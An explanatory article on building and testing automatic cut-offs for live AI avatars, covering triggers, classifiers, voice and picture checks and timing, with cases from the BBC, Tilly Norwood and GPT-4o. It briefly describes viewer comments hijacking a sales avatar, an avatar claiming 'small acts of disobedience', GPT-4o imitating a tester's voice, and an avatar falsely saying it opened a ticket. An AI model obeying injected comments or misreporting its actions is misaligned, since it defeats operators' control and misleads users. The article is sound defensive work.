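# Automatic cut-offs for live AI avatars: how they are triggered, built and tested

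## What a live AI avatar is and what a cut-off does

A live AI avatar is a generated face and voice that converses in real time. It appears on a screen and answers questions aloud, its lips moving with the words. Runway, which makes video-generation software, lists customer support, staff training and talking brand mascots among the uses of its product, and LiveKit's *Bringing AI avatars to voice agents* adds education, healthcare and mental wellness. In 2026 avatars also appeared on live British television.

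The software behind a live AI avatar composes each answer after the question arrives, and the audience hears it within seconds. Somebody sees a cartoon or pre-recorded presenter before the audience does, but no editor has a chance to remove a live avatar's answer if it is false, abusive or off-topic. The operator (the broadcaster, shop or company that puts the avatar in front of the public) therefore needs a way to stop the feed partway through. A cut-off is a mechanism that stops the avatar's output to the viewer without relying on the avatar's software to stop itself.

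### The BBC's gardening avatar

In March 2026 *Morning Live*, a daily BBC show, used an avatar named Ava to answer viewers' gardening questions on air. The item was part of AI Unpacked, a week of programmes about artificial intelligence that the BBC (2026) scheduled for 2–8 March. Most of the public detail about how the item was made comes from Runway, which supplied the avatar. Runway's *How BBC Studios Brought a Live AI Avatar to Broadcast Television* is a marketing page consisting mainly of an interview with Andy Corp, head of product at BBC Studios, the BBC's commercial arm.

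Corp says the avatar filled just over six minutes of the show and that his team had about a week from idea to delivery. They had looked at interactive avatars six to eight months earlier and found them unusable for the purpose. The page also advertises "no latency", which cannot be literally true of a system that has to hear a question before answering it. Corp himself named latency as one of the two main technical challenges, along with connecting the avatar to a live studio full of cameras and audio feeds. Dead air, meaning silence or an empty picture on a live channel, was "not an option".

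The production team chose gardening for reasons directly relevant to controlling the avatar. Viewers would have plenty of questions, the programme had experts on hand to correct the answers, and the knowledge the avatar needed was fairly self-contained. Corp says the subject feels broad but is quite bounded. The team also made the avatar visibly non-human, and the presenters told the audience what it was.

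The BBC's *AI versus experience. Can a chatbot match a gardener's expertise?* (2026) confirms the outline and adds the running order. Ava answered first, and then the gardener Mark Lane tested the advice with practical demonstrations. Afterwards the BBC printed the correct information on each topic. The correction therefore reached viewers after the answer, which protects them from being left with a wrong idea but does not keep a bad sentence off the air. Neither account mentions an automatic cut-off. That is weak evidence that there was none, since a live studio can switch to another camera, and some broadcasters delay a live feed by a few seconds so that a person can stop it.

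Limiting an avatar to one subject does not rule out harmful advice. In one of the questions, a viewer named Gloria asked which plants deter flies indoors. The BBC's printed answer includes pennyroyal, a strong repellent, but warns that it is toxic if swallowed and that owners should keep it well away from animals. It also warns that citronella can upset the stomachs of cats and dogs. An avatar that recommended pennyroyal without the toxicity warning would have stayed within gardening and still given advice that could poison a pet.

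### One question through the chain

Another viewer, Tracy, asked how to tell what type of soil she had. Neither account describes how Ava worked internally, so the steps below are the usual ones for a conversational avatar. They use Tracy's question as the example and assume she asks it aloud.

Speech recognition comes first. It turns her voice into text and has to judge when she has finished speaking. Errors here affect every later stage. If the recogniser mishears a word, the later stages may produce a good answer to a question she didn't ask.

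The text of Tracy's words then goes to a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue a text plausibly. The model also receives the operator's instructions (the prompt), which set out who the character is and what it should and should not discuss, and often some reference material. It generates the answer in tokens, each a word or part of one. At this stage the answer is readable text, and no one has heard any of it yet.

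A speech synthesiser turns the text into a voice. To shorten the pause before the avatar replies, it commonly starts on the first sentence while the model is still writing the rest, so the complete answer can rarely be approved before any of it is spoken.

Next, a rendering server animates the face. This is usually a separate machine, because rendering needs specialised graphics processors. LiveKit, whose software connects voice agents to avatar services, describes two arrangements. In the simpler one, the program that runs the conversation (the agent) sends its audio to the rendering server, waits for the video to come back and then publishes sound and picture together. This adds delay and an extra round of video encoding. To avoid that, LiveKit has the rendering server join the call as a participant, take the agent's audio and publish synchronised sound and picture straight to the call.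 Finally, the stream crosses the network to Tracy's device, which buffers a little video to smooth over interruptions. For a television programme, the stream also passes through the studio's mixing equipment and the transmission chain.

In the faster arrangement, the avatar's video no longer passes through the agent on its way to the viewer. Halting the language model prevents new sentences, but the rendering server can keep publishing any audio it already holds for the current sentence and any frames it has made in advance.

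LiveKit's software handles part of this. When a user talks over the avatar, the agent sends a message to the rendering server, which discards the frames it has prepared and switches to a listening expression. When playback ends, the server sends a message back so that the agent can determine when the user has heard the whole answer. A cut-off may well reuse this feature, but the feature works only if the agent detects the interruption and sends the message, and the server receives it and acts on it. A cut-off also has to work when either program is malfunctioning.

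The delays along the chain slow conversation, but they also give a safety check time to act. Lead time is the time between a sentence existing as text and the viewer hearing its first word. Suppose, with invented figures, that synthesis, rendering and delivery together take 0.7 seconds, which is then the lead time of the opening sentence. If that sentence takes five seconds to say, the viewer starts hearing the second sentence 5.7 seconds after the first appeared as text. If the model finished writing the second sentence one second after the first, the second has a lead time of 4.7 seconds. Models generally write faster than people talk, so lead time tends to grow as an answer goes on, and the opening words are the hardest to catch. A streaming check, which examines an answer while the model is still producing it, has to work within this lead time.

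### When one model does the listening and the talking

Some systems replace the first three stages with a single speech-to-speech model. This can shorten the pause before the avatar replies. It can also make the avatar sound more natural, because the model can respond to Tracy's tone as well as her words and can vary its own tone.

In the chain, Tracy's question and the avatar's answer both exist as text before the voice does. These texts are the easiest things for a cut-off to check, because ordinary text-checking software can read them. A speech-to-speech model doesn't have to produce either one. Many such models do supply a transcript alongside the audio, but the voice isn't made from it, so the transcript can arrive late or differ from what the viewer hears. Lead time may shrink to zero or even become negative, in which case the viewer hears the words before they exist as text anywhere.

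An operator can regain some ability to check speech before it is played by running a separate speech recogniser on the model's output and holding the audio until the recogniser has caught up. This brings back the pause that the single model was supposed to remove. The transcript also leaves out anything conveyed only by the voice, such as a sneer or an imitation of a real person. Rendering and streaming are unchanged, so the operator can still stop the sound and picture at those stages, but it is harder to find out in time that a cut-off is needed.

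### Three grades of script

Whether an avatar has gone wrong depends on what its operator wanted from it. Here, "script" means the range of topics, claims and behaviour the operator has approved. Scripts come in three grades: fixed lines, a bounded subject, and an open persona.

An avatar with fixed lines chooses among answers that people have written or reviewed beforehand. The operator can read every line, have a lawyer read it and even render the video in advance. This is the only grade that allows a complete check of what the avatar may say, because the list of lines is finite and usually short. The software can still choose the wrong line. For example, it might play "Yes, that one is safe for dogs" in reply to a question about pennyroyal, which is toxic to dogs.

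Ava belonged to the middle grade, in which the operator fixes the subject and supplies the knowledge, and the model writes the sentences. Reviewers can check only a sample of the possible answers in advance. A forty-word answer takes about sixteen seconds to say at 150 words a minute. If the model had two acceptable choices at each word, it could produce 2^40 different answers, or about 1.1 trillion, and a reviewer reading one every second without a break would need roughly 35,000 years. The real number of choices is larger, and this calculation covers only one question, while the public can ask anything. Repeating a question may also produce a different answer, because these systems normally pick their words partly at random.

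Runway promises customers complete control over what a character knows and how it speaks. Corp, a satisfied customer, says that controllability still has to improve and that finer control in real-time settings would reduce trial and error. Both statements can be true, because an operator can have full control of the settings and still not know what the character will say next.

An avatar with an open persona has a character and hardly any limit on subject. The best-known case in 2026 is Tilly Norwood, an "AI actress" from the London production company Particle6, whose maker, Eline van der Velden, offered it to journalists for live interviews. *AI actress Tilly Norwood hints that she can tell lies* (Edwards, 2026) describes the character as a fifteen-page prompt that van der Velden refined over thousands of attempts. During Edwards's interview, the avatar could see him through a laptop camera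 and correctly worked out which conference he was attending. It also offered to do "a very good read of a person in their grave". In another video interview, described in CBS News' *Why my interview with AI actor Tilly Norwood creeped me out*, it joked about the age of Leonardo DiCaprio's girlfriends. On Piers Morgan's programme it broke off an answer and spoke Chinese for more than ten seconds. Nobody has established why, according to Gulf News' *AI 'actress' suddenly starts speaking Chinese during TV interview*.

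It is hard to say which of these remarks were off script. The avatar told Edwards that it had been practising small acts of disobedience, such as giving answers that were not quite approved. Van der Velden explained that she had written a taste for little lies into the character's prompt, so the remark was in character, although nobody had approved it and it sounds like something a cut-off should catch.

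Test results for an open persona also become less reliable when the underlying language model changes. Van der Velden told Edwards that the prompt works equally well on any of the major language models, and she told CBS News that her company can change the model it uses. Switching is useful if one supplier's model causes problems, but a long record of good behaviour on one model is only weak evidence of how the next will behave, even if the prompt, face and voice stay the same.

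### The cut-off and its two kinds of error

When the same avatar appeared live on ITV's *Good Morning Britain* in September 2026, van der Velden said in the studio that she did not know what it would say. LBC's *GMB presenter ‘rageful’ after interview with AI actress Tilly Norwood* quotes her as hoping that it would "stay within what I've asked her to". The avatar told the presenters that it had very strict guardrails, but this was model output and no evidence either way of whether they existed. Instructions in a prompt shape what a model says, often strongly, but they work only if the model follows them. A cut-off is therefore defined as working without the avatar's cooperation, so its mechanism has to be outside the part that might misbehave.

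Every cut-off has a trigger, the condition that makes it fire. The trigger might be a banned phrase in the text, a score from a program that judges whether an answer is still about gardening, or a producer pressing a button. It can be wrong in two ways. A false trip is a cut-off that fires when nothing was wrong. Gardeners talk innocently about weed, poison and killing slugs, so a crude word filter would take Ava off the air in the middle of sound advice. A missed trip is a cut-off that fires too late or not at all. A late cut-off counts as missed because the viewer has already heard the mistake, even if the feed stops only half a second after the avatar names the wrong plant.

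Making a trigger stricter generally means fewer missed trips but more false ones. An operator should set the balance according to how much harm each error would do. For the BBC, a false trip would have meant a gap in a live programme in front of more than a million people, if Runway's audience figure is right. For an avatar that answers questions about medicines, a missed trip could be far worse than a few seconds of blank screen.

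The harm done by a false trip also depends on the safe state, which is what the system shows and does once the cut-off has fired, for example a holding screen with the sound off. On *Morning Live*, the director could have cut to Mark Lane, who was in the studio and knew the answer. A shop's website has nobody to take over at three in the morning. The safe state also has to cover actions, because an avatar may have tools, which are connections to other software that let it do more than talk. Runway says that its characters can open support tickets and take customers' orders. The cut-off therefore has to stop an order that is still going through, as well as blank the screen.

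It is not known how many avatar operators have a working cut-off. The closest figure is for AI agents in general, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. The survey was about office software, so it is weak evidence about television studios, but it suggests that operators often deploy a system before working out how to stop it.

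### Not the same as shutting down a model

Much of the talk of AI "kill switches" in 2026 concerned whole frontier models, the most powerful AI systems. In the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require developers to remain able to shut these models down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It would apply only to systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing and which earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September, eight days after the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name, as ITPro reports. Bills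 that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that AI rules will be hard to pass in the next one.

An avatar cut-off is much narrower than a model shutdown because it stops one feed and leaves the underlying model running for everybody else. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall interviews Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who calls a global shutdown almost impossible and a local one technically trivial, a matter of unplugging a cable. In a television studio, unplugging the cable produces dead air, and a person or system still has to decide within about a second that a sentence warrants it. If a government ordered the shutdown of a model on which an avatar depended, the avatar would have nothing more to say in mid-conversation, and its operator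 would need a safe state ready for that as well.

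## What counts as leaving the script

A person or an automatic trigger has to detect that the avatar has gone wrong before a cut-off can fire. An automatic trigger takes part of the conversation as input, applies a rule to it and outputs either a yes or no, or a score that the operator compares with a threshold. The input can be the user's words, the words the avatar is about to say, the avatar's voice or picture, or the state of the session, such as the language in use.

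### The user's words

The earliest a check can run is when the question exists as text and the model has not yet begun to answer. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails*, a guide to software that relays requests between applications and language models, describes such a check. A voice session stays open for many questions, so the software checks each one separately. It normally either passes the question on or withholds it, in which case the audience never hears an answer.

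This trigger is weak because it judges an answer by its question. Gloria's question about plants that deter flies was harmless, but an answer that left out the danger of pennyroyal would not have been. If a viewer asks how to poison a neighbour's hedge, the avatar may politely refuse, leaving nothing to cut off. Speech recognition can also introduce errors. "Ants" and "aunts" sound the same in many American accents, so a question about killing ants in the kitchen could reach the check as one about killing aunts.

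Users can also take control of an avatar through what they say. Chinese companies use avatars to sell goods on live video streams, where viewers type comments and a language model composes the replies. In 2025 one of these avatars obeyed a viewer's comment and meowed for 46 seconds, according to Inc. Russia, citing a report by Wired. According to the same account, an avatar modelled on an employee of the printer brand Brother sold $2,500 worth of goods in its first two hours. At that rate, a seller would lose about $16 in sales during a 46-second interruption, but could lose far more if a comment made the avatar promise a 90% discount.

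The avatar could make this mistake because a language model receives the operator's instructions and the viewers' comments as one continuous text, both in ordinary language, and has to infer which to obey. Operators should therefore treat comments as data. The avatar may answer them, but they should not be allowed to change how the avatar behaves. In practice, the software labels each comment as coming from the public, keeps it separate from the operator's instructions and never lets a comment alone trigger a tool.

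Labels help only if the model follows them, so some products add a trigger for comments that try to override the instructions. *Guardrails*, a guide to Google Cloud's software for building agents, describes a "prompt guard" that screens text for such attempts, which Google calls basic protection. People often correct themselves, so the guard is likely to trip on some harmless comments, such as "Forget what I said about roses, tell me about lilies."

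### The avatar's planned words

For most rules, the best input is text that the model has written but the synthesiser has not yet spoken, because the audience is about to hear it. The lead time limits how much of this text a check can process before it is spoken.

The simplest rule is a list of banned terms. Google Cloud's version lets the operator apply the list to the user's words, the agent's words or both. It can match whole words, any mention, or a pattern, such as any run of sixteen digits that might be a card number. The output is a match or no match. The check is fast, and a lawyer can read the whole list. But if "any mention" includes letters inside longer words, as the name suggests, a ban on "ass" would cut Ava off when she said "grass". Matching whole words solves that problem, but a ban on "hoe" as an insult would still cut her off for mentioning the garden tool. Failing to catch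 dangerous remarks is more serious. "Rub the leaves into your dog's bedding" contains no word that anyone would ban, but it could be dangerous, depending on the plant.

An allowed-topic classifier estimates whether a piece of text belongs to the approved subject, instead of checking it against a list of what the avatar must not say. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) defines this as a function F(S, U), where S is the operator's prompt and U is the user's. The function returns 1 if U is off-topic and 0 if it is not. It can also return a score between 0 and 1 for how likely U is to be off-topic, which lets the operator balance false trips against missed ones.

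The paper tests two designs. In one, a small model with 33 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) encodes the two prompts separately, and a final layer compares the results. In the other, the model reads both prompts as a single sequence, so it can relate individual words in the question to individual words in the instructions. With separate encoding, an avatar's software can encode the operator's prompt once and reuse the result for every question. Reading the prompts together generally gives the model more information, but it must then read the operator's prompt again for each question.

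Because S is an input, an operator can in principle change the subject from gardening to banking without training a new classifier. But the method was built for users' questions, so an operator who used it on the avatar's answers would have to measure its accuracy again. The hardest cases are those that overlap with another subject. "Does compost attract rats?" is partly about pest control and "Is this lily safe for my cat?" is partly veterinary, but both belong in a gardening programme. Small talk is also hard to classify, because "Good morning, Gloria, lovely to hear from you" has nothing to do with gardening.

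### Similarity to approved material

An operator who has a set of approved passages can measure how close each planned sentence comes to them. An embedding model, the same kind of software that does the separate encoding described above, turns a passage into a list of numbers called a vector. Passages with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

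cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²), and |b| is the length of b. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

This example uses vectors of three invented numbers, though real vectors usually have hundreds. Suppose the approved passage for Tracy's question tells her to squeeze a handful of damp soil and explains that clay stays in a lump while sand falls apart. Its vector is (2, 2, 1), which has a length of 3. The operator has set the threshold at 0.75, and the trigger fires on any score below that.

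Ava's planned answer is "If it holds its shape when you squeeze it, you've got clay", which has the vector (2, 1, 2), also of length 3. The top line of the formula is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 and the bottom line is 3 × 3 = 9, so the similarity is 0.89 and the answer goes out. If Ava starts talking about mortgages instead, with the vector (2, −1, 2), the top line is 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, so the similarity is 0.44 and the trigger fires.

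Suppose Ava gets it backwards and says that sand stays in a lump while clay falls apart. This sentence has nearly the same words as the approved passage, so its vector might be (3, 2, 1). The top line is 6 + 4 + 1 = 11, the bottom line is 3 × √14, or about 11.2, and the similarity is 0.98. The false answer scores higher than the true one, so any threshold strict enough to stop it would also stop the true answer. These numbers are invented, but real embeddings also generally capture what a passage is about much better than whether it is right. A similarity rule is therefore a reasonable way to keep an avatar on its subject, but it doesn't check facts well.

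With many approved passages, the software compares the planned sentence with all of them and keeps the highest score.

### A second model as judge

The most flexible rule is a written policy that a second language model applies. This judge model receives the policy and the planned answer, and returns a verdict, often with a reason. Google Cloud lets operators write their own rules in plain language, or in program code for more precision. The operator of a gardening programme might write: "When recommending a plant as a repellent, mention any danger to pets." A list of banned terms can't express this rule, because the fault is a missing warning.

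Omissions are also hard to detect for a judge that reads an answer in pieces. After "Pennyroyal is very good at keeping flies away", the warning may come next. A judge that fires immediately makes a false trip whenever the next sentence contains the warning, but one that waits may let the viewer hear half of a dangerous answer. The judge is also a language model, so it can misread the policy or give different verdicts on the same sentence. If it reads the viewer's comments for context, the viewer can try to influence it through them, just as they can the avatar, so the judge also has to treat viewer text as data rather than instructions.

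Tavus, which sells conversational video avatars, describes a similar product in *Guardrails*. The operator writes each condition in ordinary language, in at most 1,000 characters, and can attach up to 50 conditions to an avatar. Tavus recommends stating who is doing what, and under what circumstances. One of its examples is a user reading out credit card numbers or passwords. Each condition is either verbal or visual. A visual condition uses the participant's camera and can detect, for example, a second person coming into view.

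The guardrails steer the avatar, much as a prompt does, and software continuously checks for violations in the background. When the software finds one, it can send the operator's application a message with the name of the guardrail and the reason. It can also notify a server, for instance to alert the staff on duty. Neither notification stops the avatar, so the operator has to write software that ends the feed when it receives the message.

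Tavus introduces guardrails as guidelines that the avatar will follow rigorously, but then warns that they are not guaranteed to prevent all misbehaviour. It is safer to design on the assumption that they can fail. Tavus also describes the verbal conditions as applying to what the participant says or types, yet several of its examples restrict what the avatar may say, such as a ban on discussing competitors, so it is unclear whether the conditions cover the avatar's speech too. An operator who needs a notification when the avatar itself breaks a rule should make it break one in a test and check whether the notification arrives.

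### Off topic is not the same as harmful

Topic and harm should be scored separately. A trigger that checks only the topic would let through pennyroyal advice that lacks its warning, and one that checks only for harm would not fire if Ava gave yesterday's football scores. A combined score would have to rate the football scores as dangerous or the pennyroyal advice as a minor digression.

An open persona may have no set topic to enforce. Neuro-sama is an animated character, controlled by a language model, that plays games, sings and chats with viewers on the streaming platform Twitch. *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot* (Hu and Freeman, 2026) reports that Twitch temporarily banned the character for "hateful conduct" in early 2023, after it made remarks that included scepticism about the Holocaust. Almost any subject was within the character's range, so a topic classifier would have had little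 to flag, and only a trigger for harm could have caught the remarks.

Operators often get part of the harm trigger from their supplier. OpenAI runs classifiers over conversations that use its Realtime API, the service through which other companies build on its voice models, and can halt those that break its rules on harmful content. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) says developers can add their own guardrails. Operators need these to keep an avatar on script, because OpenAI applies the same rules to a gardening programme as to a bank, even though a gardening programme wouldn't want its avatar to give banking advice.

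The two triggers may also call for different responses. An avatar that drifts off topic usually needs to be steered back to its subject, but doing that in an emergency could be disastrous. Suppose a caller tells Ava that her toddler has just swallowed laburnum seeds, which are poisonous. A topic trigger might classify this as a medical question and make Ava reply that she can only talk about gardening. A separate harm trigger with priority over the topic trigger would let the operator send the caller to emergency help instead.

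### The voice

An avatar can say approved words in the wrong voice. A voice trigger checks the audio itself, usually by requiring it to match a reference recording. A common method turns each voice into a vector and compares the two using cosine similarity, as with the soil advice above.

The best-documented case comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could take in and produce speech directly. During testing, the model occasionally imitated the person talking to it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes a recording in which the model bursts out with "No!" and continues in a voice much like the tester's, which a transcript would show only as an interruption.

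OpenAI trained the model to use only a few preset voices, made with voice actors, and added a separate classifier that checked the output as the model produced it. If the voice in the output did not match the chosen one, the classifier blocked the output and the system ended the conversation. This closely fits the definition of a cut-off because it did not depend on the model following its training.

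In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every deviation that OpenAI counted as meaningful, a recall of 1.0, both in English and in other languages. Its precision, the share of its firings that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one firing in 25 was false in English and one in 20 elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledged that it was disconnecting more non-English conversations than necessary.

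These are unusually good figures for a trigger, but they come from the company that built it. The test clips included other preset voices, the model copying a voice from its prompt, and various human speakers. OpenAI does not give the number of clips or the share that had the correct voice, and precision depends heavily on that share. In ordinary use the model seldom strayed from its preset voice, so the classifier would have had many more chances to fire wrongly than rightly, and far more than one in 25 of its firings could have been false.

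OpenAI's accounts of its later voice models describe broader checks and do not mention a voice-matching classifier. *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) lists classifiers for harmful content, and preset voices as a protection against impersonation. The May 2026 model GPT-Realtime-2 has the same content classifiers. For the models of July 2026, which can listen and talk at the same time, the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a system that checks both sides of the conversation as it unfolds. The system can steer or interrupt an answer, play a spoken safety message or, in more serious cases, end the call.

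OpenAI may have kept the older classifier without mentioning it, or it may no longer need one. Its testers found that the July models complied with the policy on voice cloning and impersonation even without the surrounding safeguards. That is encouraging, but an operator who wants a cut-off for the voice still needs a check outside the models.

Google Cloud offers a voice trigger called an "audio quality supervisor", which can detect a voice that changes over time and audio that doesn't match the text the model generated. The mismatch check is particularly useful with speech-to-speech models, whose transcripts may be wrong. It would typically trip falsely on harmless differences, such as when the transcript has "10cm" and the audio has "ten centimetres". Voice triggers can also mistake a whisper, a laugh or a burst of excitement for a different speaker.

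### The picture

Neither Tavus's guide nor Google's includes a trigger for the avatar's own picture. Tavus's visual conditions apply to the person at the other end of the call, and Google's supervisor covers only sound. But the renderer can fail while the words and voice are fine. Inc. Russia mentions that Chinese sales avatars are sometimes recognisable as artificial because they hesitate or gesture out of time with their speech.

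A basic picture trigger might measure how much the finished video changes from one frame to the next and fire if there is almost no change for two seconds. This would catch a frozen face, but it could also fire by mistake when an avatar is listening quietly and hardly moving. It would miss a renderer stuck repeating the same two seconds of nodding, because the frames keep changing. Other rules can compare the face with an approved image or measure whether the lips move in time with the sound. These rules produce scores that need thresholds, as the text rules do, and a turned head or a hand in front of the mouth can make the scores unreliable.

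Judging what a picture means is harder. A smile that suits a question about sweet peas is wrong for one about a dead pet, so a trigger for unsuitable expressions has to use the words of the conversation as well as the video frames.

### The state of the session

Some faults can be detected only if a trigger checks more than the individual sentence. On Piers Morgan's programme, Tilly Norwood's fault was switching to Chinese during an interview in English. The words themselves may have been entirely innocent, in which case neither a harm trigger nor a multilingual topic trigger would have fired.

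A trigger for language changes passes the planned text, or a transcript of the audio, to a program that identifies languages. The program returns its best guess and a confidence score, and the trigger might fire on any full sentence identified with high confidence as not English. Short pieces of text are the main source of error. When Ava discusses foxgloves, she will sometimes say *Digitalis purpurea*, and a trigger that reads two or three words at a time may wrongly register a switch to Latin. Operators with multilingual customers need to approve a list of languages, and may want to let the avatar change language only after the user does.

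OpenAI's *Realtime prompting guide* suggests putting an explicit language constraint in the prompt as well, to keep the model in the intended language even when there is background noise or the user mixes languages. This should make switches rarer, so the trigger fires less often, but it works only if the model follows the constraint.

The record of a session can also show what the avatar failed to do. Google Cloud has a supervisor that looks for missed tool calls, where the conversation required the agent to use a tool and it did not. For example, an avatar might tell a customer that it has opened a support ticket when no ticket exists. The sentence is polite, on topic and in the right voice, and only a comparison with the log of tool calls shows that it is false. The supervisor has to infer from the conversation that a call was required, so it may wrongly report a missed call when a customer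 only asks how tickets work.

Repetition is easier to detect. A rule that fires when one word makes up most of the last twenty words would have caught the meowing avatar within its first few seconds. The rule would need an exception for avatars that sing.

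## Checking the words before the viewer hears them

A trigger can correctly classify a planned sentence as dangerous, but only after the viewer has heard it. Whether the cut-off acts in time depends on three durations, which an operator can measure.

### The timing condition

Start a clock at the moment a sentence exists as text. The viewer hears its first word after L seconds, which is the lead time. The check reaches its verdict after C seconds, and stopping the output takes another S seconds, the switching time. The avatar therefore falls silent at C + S, and the viewer hears none of the sentence if

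C + S ≤ L

Otherwise about C + S − L seconds of it leak out.

Suppose a judge model takes 1.5 seconds to read the sentence, switching takes 0.2 seconds and the lead time is 0.6 seconds. The sound stops 1.7 seconds after the sentence appeared as text, so the viewer hears the first 1.1 seconds of speech. At 150 words a minute, or 2.5 words a second, that is nearly three words. They might be harmless, such as "Well, that depends", but they could also be "Yes, they can" in reply to somebody asking whether dogs can eat foxglove, which is poisonous.

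The same slow judge still finishes in time for later sentences. In the earlier example, the second sentence had a lead time of 4.7 seconds, so a check and switch taking 1.7 seconds would leave 3 seconds to spare.

C also varies from one check to the next, so an operator should put the time of a slow check into the formula rather than the average. If one check in a hundred takes 1.5 seconds on a busy evening, the cut-off will be late for one in a hundred bad opening sentences. A sample log in *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, records a check that took 240 milliseconds, which would leave 0.16 seconds to spare with the switching and lead times above. But the log is there to show developers the format, and the check covered only 39 characters of a user's request.

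Many products also wait for a fixed amount of text to build up before they check it. If that wait lasts W seconds after the sentence is complete, the leak becomes W + C + S − L. When checks are fast, W is often the largest term.

### What a buffer costs

An operator who can't speed up the check can delay the sound and picture instead. A buffer of B seconds changes the condition to C + S ≤ L + B, so a 1.1-second buffer would stop the leak in the example.

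In a two-way conversation, this buffer makes the user wait 1.1 seconds longer for every answer. OpenAI says it minimised buffering throughout GPT-Live, its 2026 voice system, to reach the sub-second responsiveness people expect in conversation. The buffer alone would take longer than that. Avatars can be slower even without it. The mean response delay in DeepSpeak-Agentic, a research dataset of avatar conversations, was 3.79 seconds, and the buffer would lengthen a delay like that by almost a third.

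A buffer can also keep Ava talking after someone interrupts her. When Tracy starts to talk over Ava, the buffer still holds 1.1 seconds of Ava's speech, which will play unless the software empties the buffer at once.

The opening words have the shortest lead time, so delaying only those can be enough. The avatar could begin with a fixed line that people have approved in advance, such as "Let me think about that", which takes two seconds to say, while the software prepares and checks the real answer. This doesn't reduce safety, but a viewer who hears the line before every answer will get tired of it.

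A one-way broadcast can tolerate a much longer delay. Viewers at home don't take part in the conversation, so they don't notice if the programme reaches them ten seconds late, and a ten-second buffer would give even a very slow judge time to finish. The buffer has to come after the studio, though, because the presenters and Mark Lane need to hear Ava immediately. They would still hear an insult that never reached the audience. A shopping stream falls in between, because its viewers type their questions and can wait a few seconds for a reply.

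### Four ways to arrange the check

The software can check the whole answer before releasing it, check and release one sentence at a time, check overlapping chunks of text, or release everything immediately and check it in parallel. To compare these methods, suppose Ava gives a forty-word answer in four sentences of ten words. The model writes 20 words a second, so it finishes each sentence in half a second. Ava takes four seconds to say each one. Synthesis, rendering and delivery take 0.6 seconds, and switching takes 0.2 seconds. Times in the table are measured from when the model starts writing. All the figures are invented but plausible.

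| Arrangement | First word heard, 0.3-second check | First word heard, 1.5-second check | Leak from a bad first sentence, 1.5-second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer before release | 2.9 s | 4.1 s | none |
| Each sentence before release | 1.4 s | 2.6 s | none |
| Chunks of 50 tokens before release | 2.8 s | 4.0 s | none |
| Release at once, check each sentence in parallel | 1.1 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |

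The simplest arrangement is to check the whole answer after the model finishes writing it and before the synthesiser starts. This check can detect a missing warning, but the delay grows with the length of the answer. The developers of GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's text chatbot, chose this arrangement for a pilot. According to *Output guardrails* (2024), a record of the decision, they added the check after testers exposed problems that the team did not think a better prompt would solve. They considered a separate model call for each rule but chose a single call covering all the rules, because several calls would have been slower and more expensive. They also planned to monitor the false-positive rate. People may accept waiting a few seconds for a text reply, but the same pause in speech sounds like a broken connection.

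Checking each sentence before release makes the viewer wait much less. The model finishes the first sentence, the check passes it, and the synthesiser begins while the model is writing the second. Only the first sentence adds to the wait. With the 1.5-second check, the second sentence passes 2.5 seconds after the model starts writing, before the viewer hears any of the first.

Amazon and Microsoft both offer something close to this by default, but their services split text into chunks that may not match sentences. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a synchronous mode in which Amazon Bedrock, a service that supplies language models, holds back one or more chunks until the scan is complete. Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a guide to OpenAI's models on the Azure cloud, describes a default filter that also releases text only after vetting it. Neither company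 gives its chunk size, so an operator has to measure the delay.

To catch a missing warning, such as the one about pennyroyal, the operator can add a second check that covers the whole answer and runs while the avatar is talking. In the example, the model finishes writing after two seconds and the avatar finishes talking after more than seventeen. If the second check finds no warning, the software has time to add one without cutting the feed.

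Overlapping chunks help catch a forbidden phrase that begins in one piece of text and ends in the next. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source software for putting rules around a language model, collects 200 tokens at a time by default. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the software checks tokens 1 to 200, then tokens 151 to 400, so the second check repeats the last 50 tokens of the first chunk. Any phrase of up to 51 tokens that crosses the boundary therefore appears whole in the second check, but by then the software has already released the beginning of the phrase.

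These sizes suit text on a screen better than speech. An avatar needs chunks of about one sentence. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so 200 tokens take a minute to say, and Ava's forty-word answer would never fill the first chunk. NVIDIA also suggests a low-latency setting of 50 tokens with 20 of overlap, but that is still 15 seconds of speech, which is why chunks hardly improve on a whole-answer check in the table. The "safety-first" setting, 300 tokens with 75 of overlap, takes a minute and a half to say.

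Smaller chunks require more work. For a 600-token answer, the default setting makes three checks and reads 700 tokens, counting tokens read more than once, while the low-latency setting makes twelve checks and reads 820.

By default, NVIDIA's software also passes each chunk of text on before checking it, which an operator could easily overlook. NVIDIA warns that the user will already have received any text that the check then blocks. In an avatar, the text goes to the speech synthesiser first, so there is still some time to stop the words before the viewer hears them. But when the check blocks text, the stream just ends with an error message. As with Tavus's notifications, the operator has to turn this message into a command that stops the voice and face. The safety-first setting checks each chunk before releasing it.

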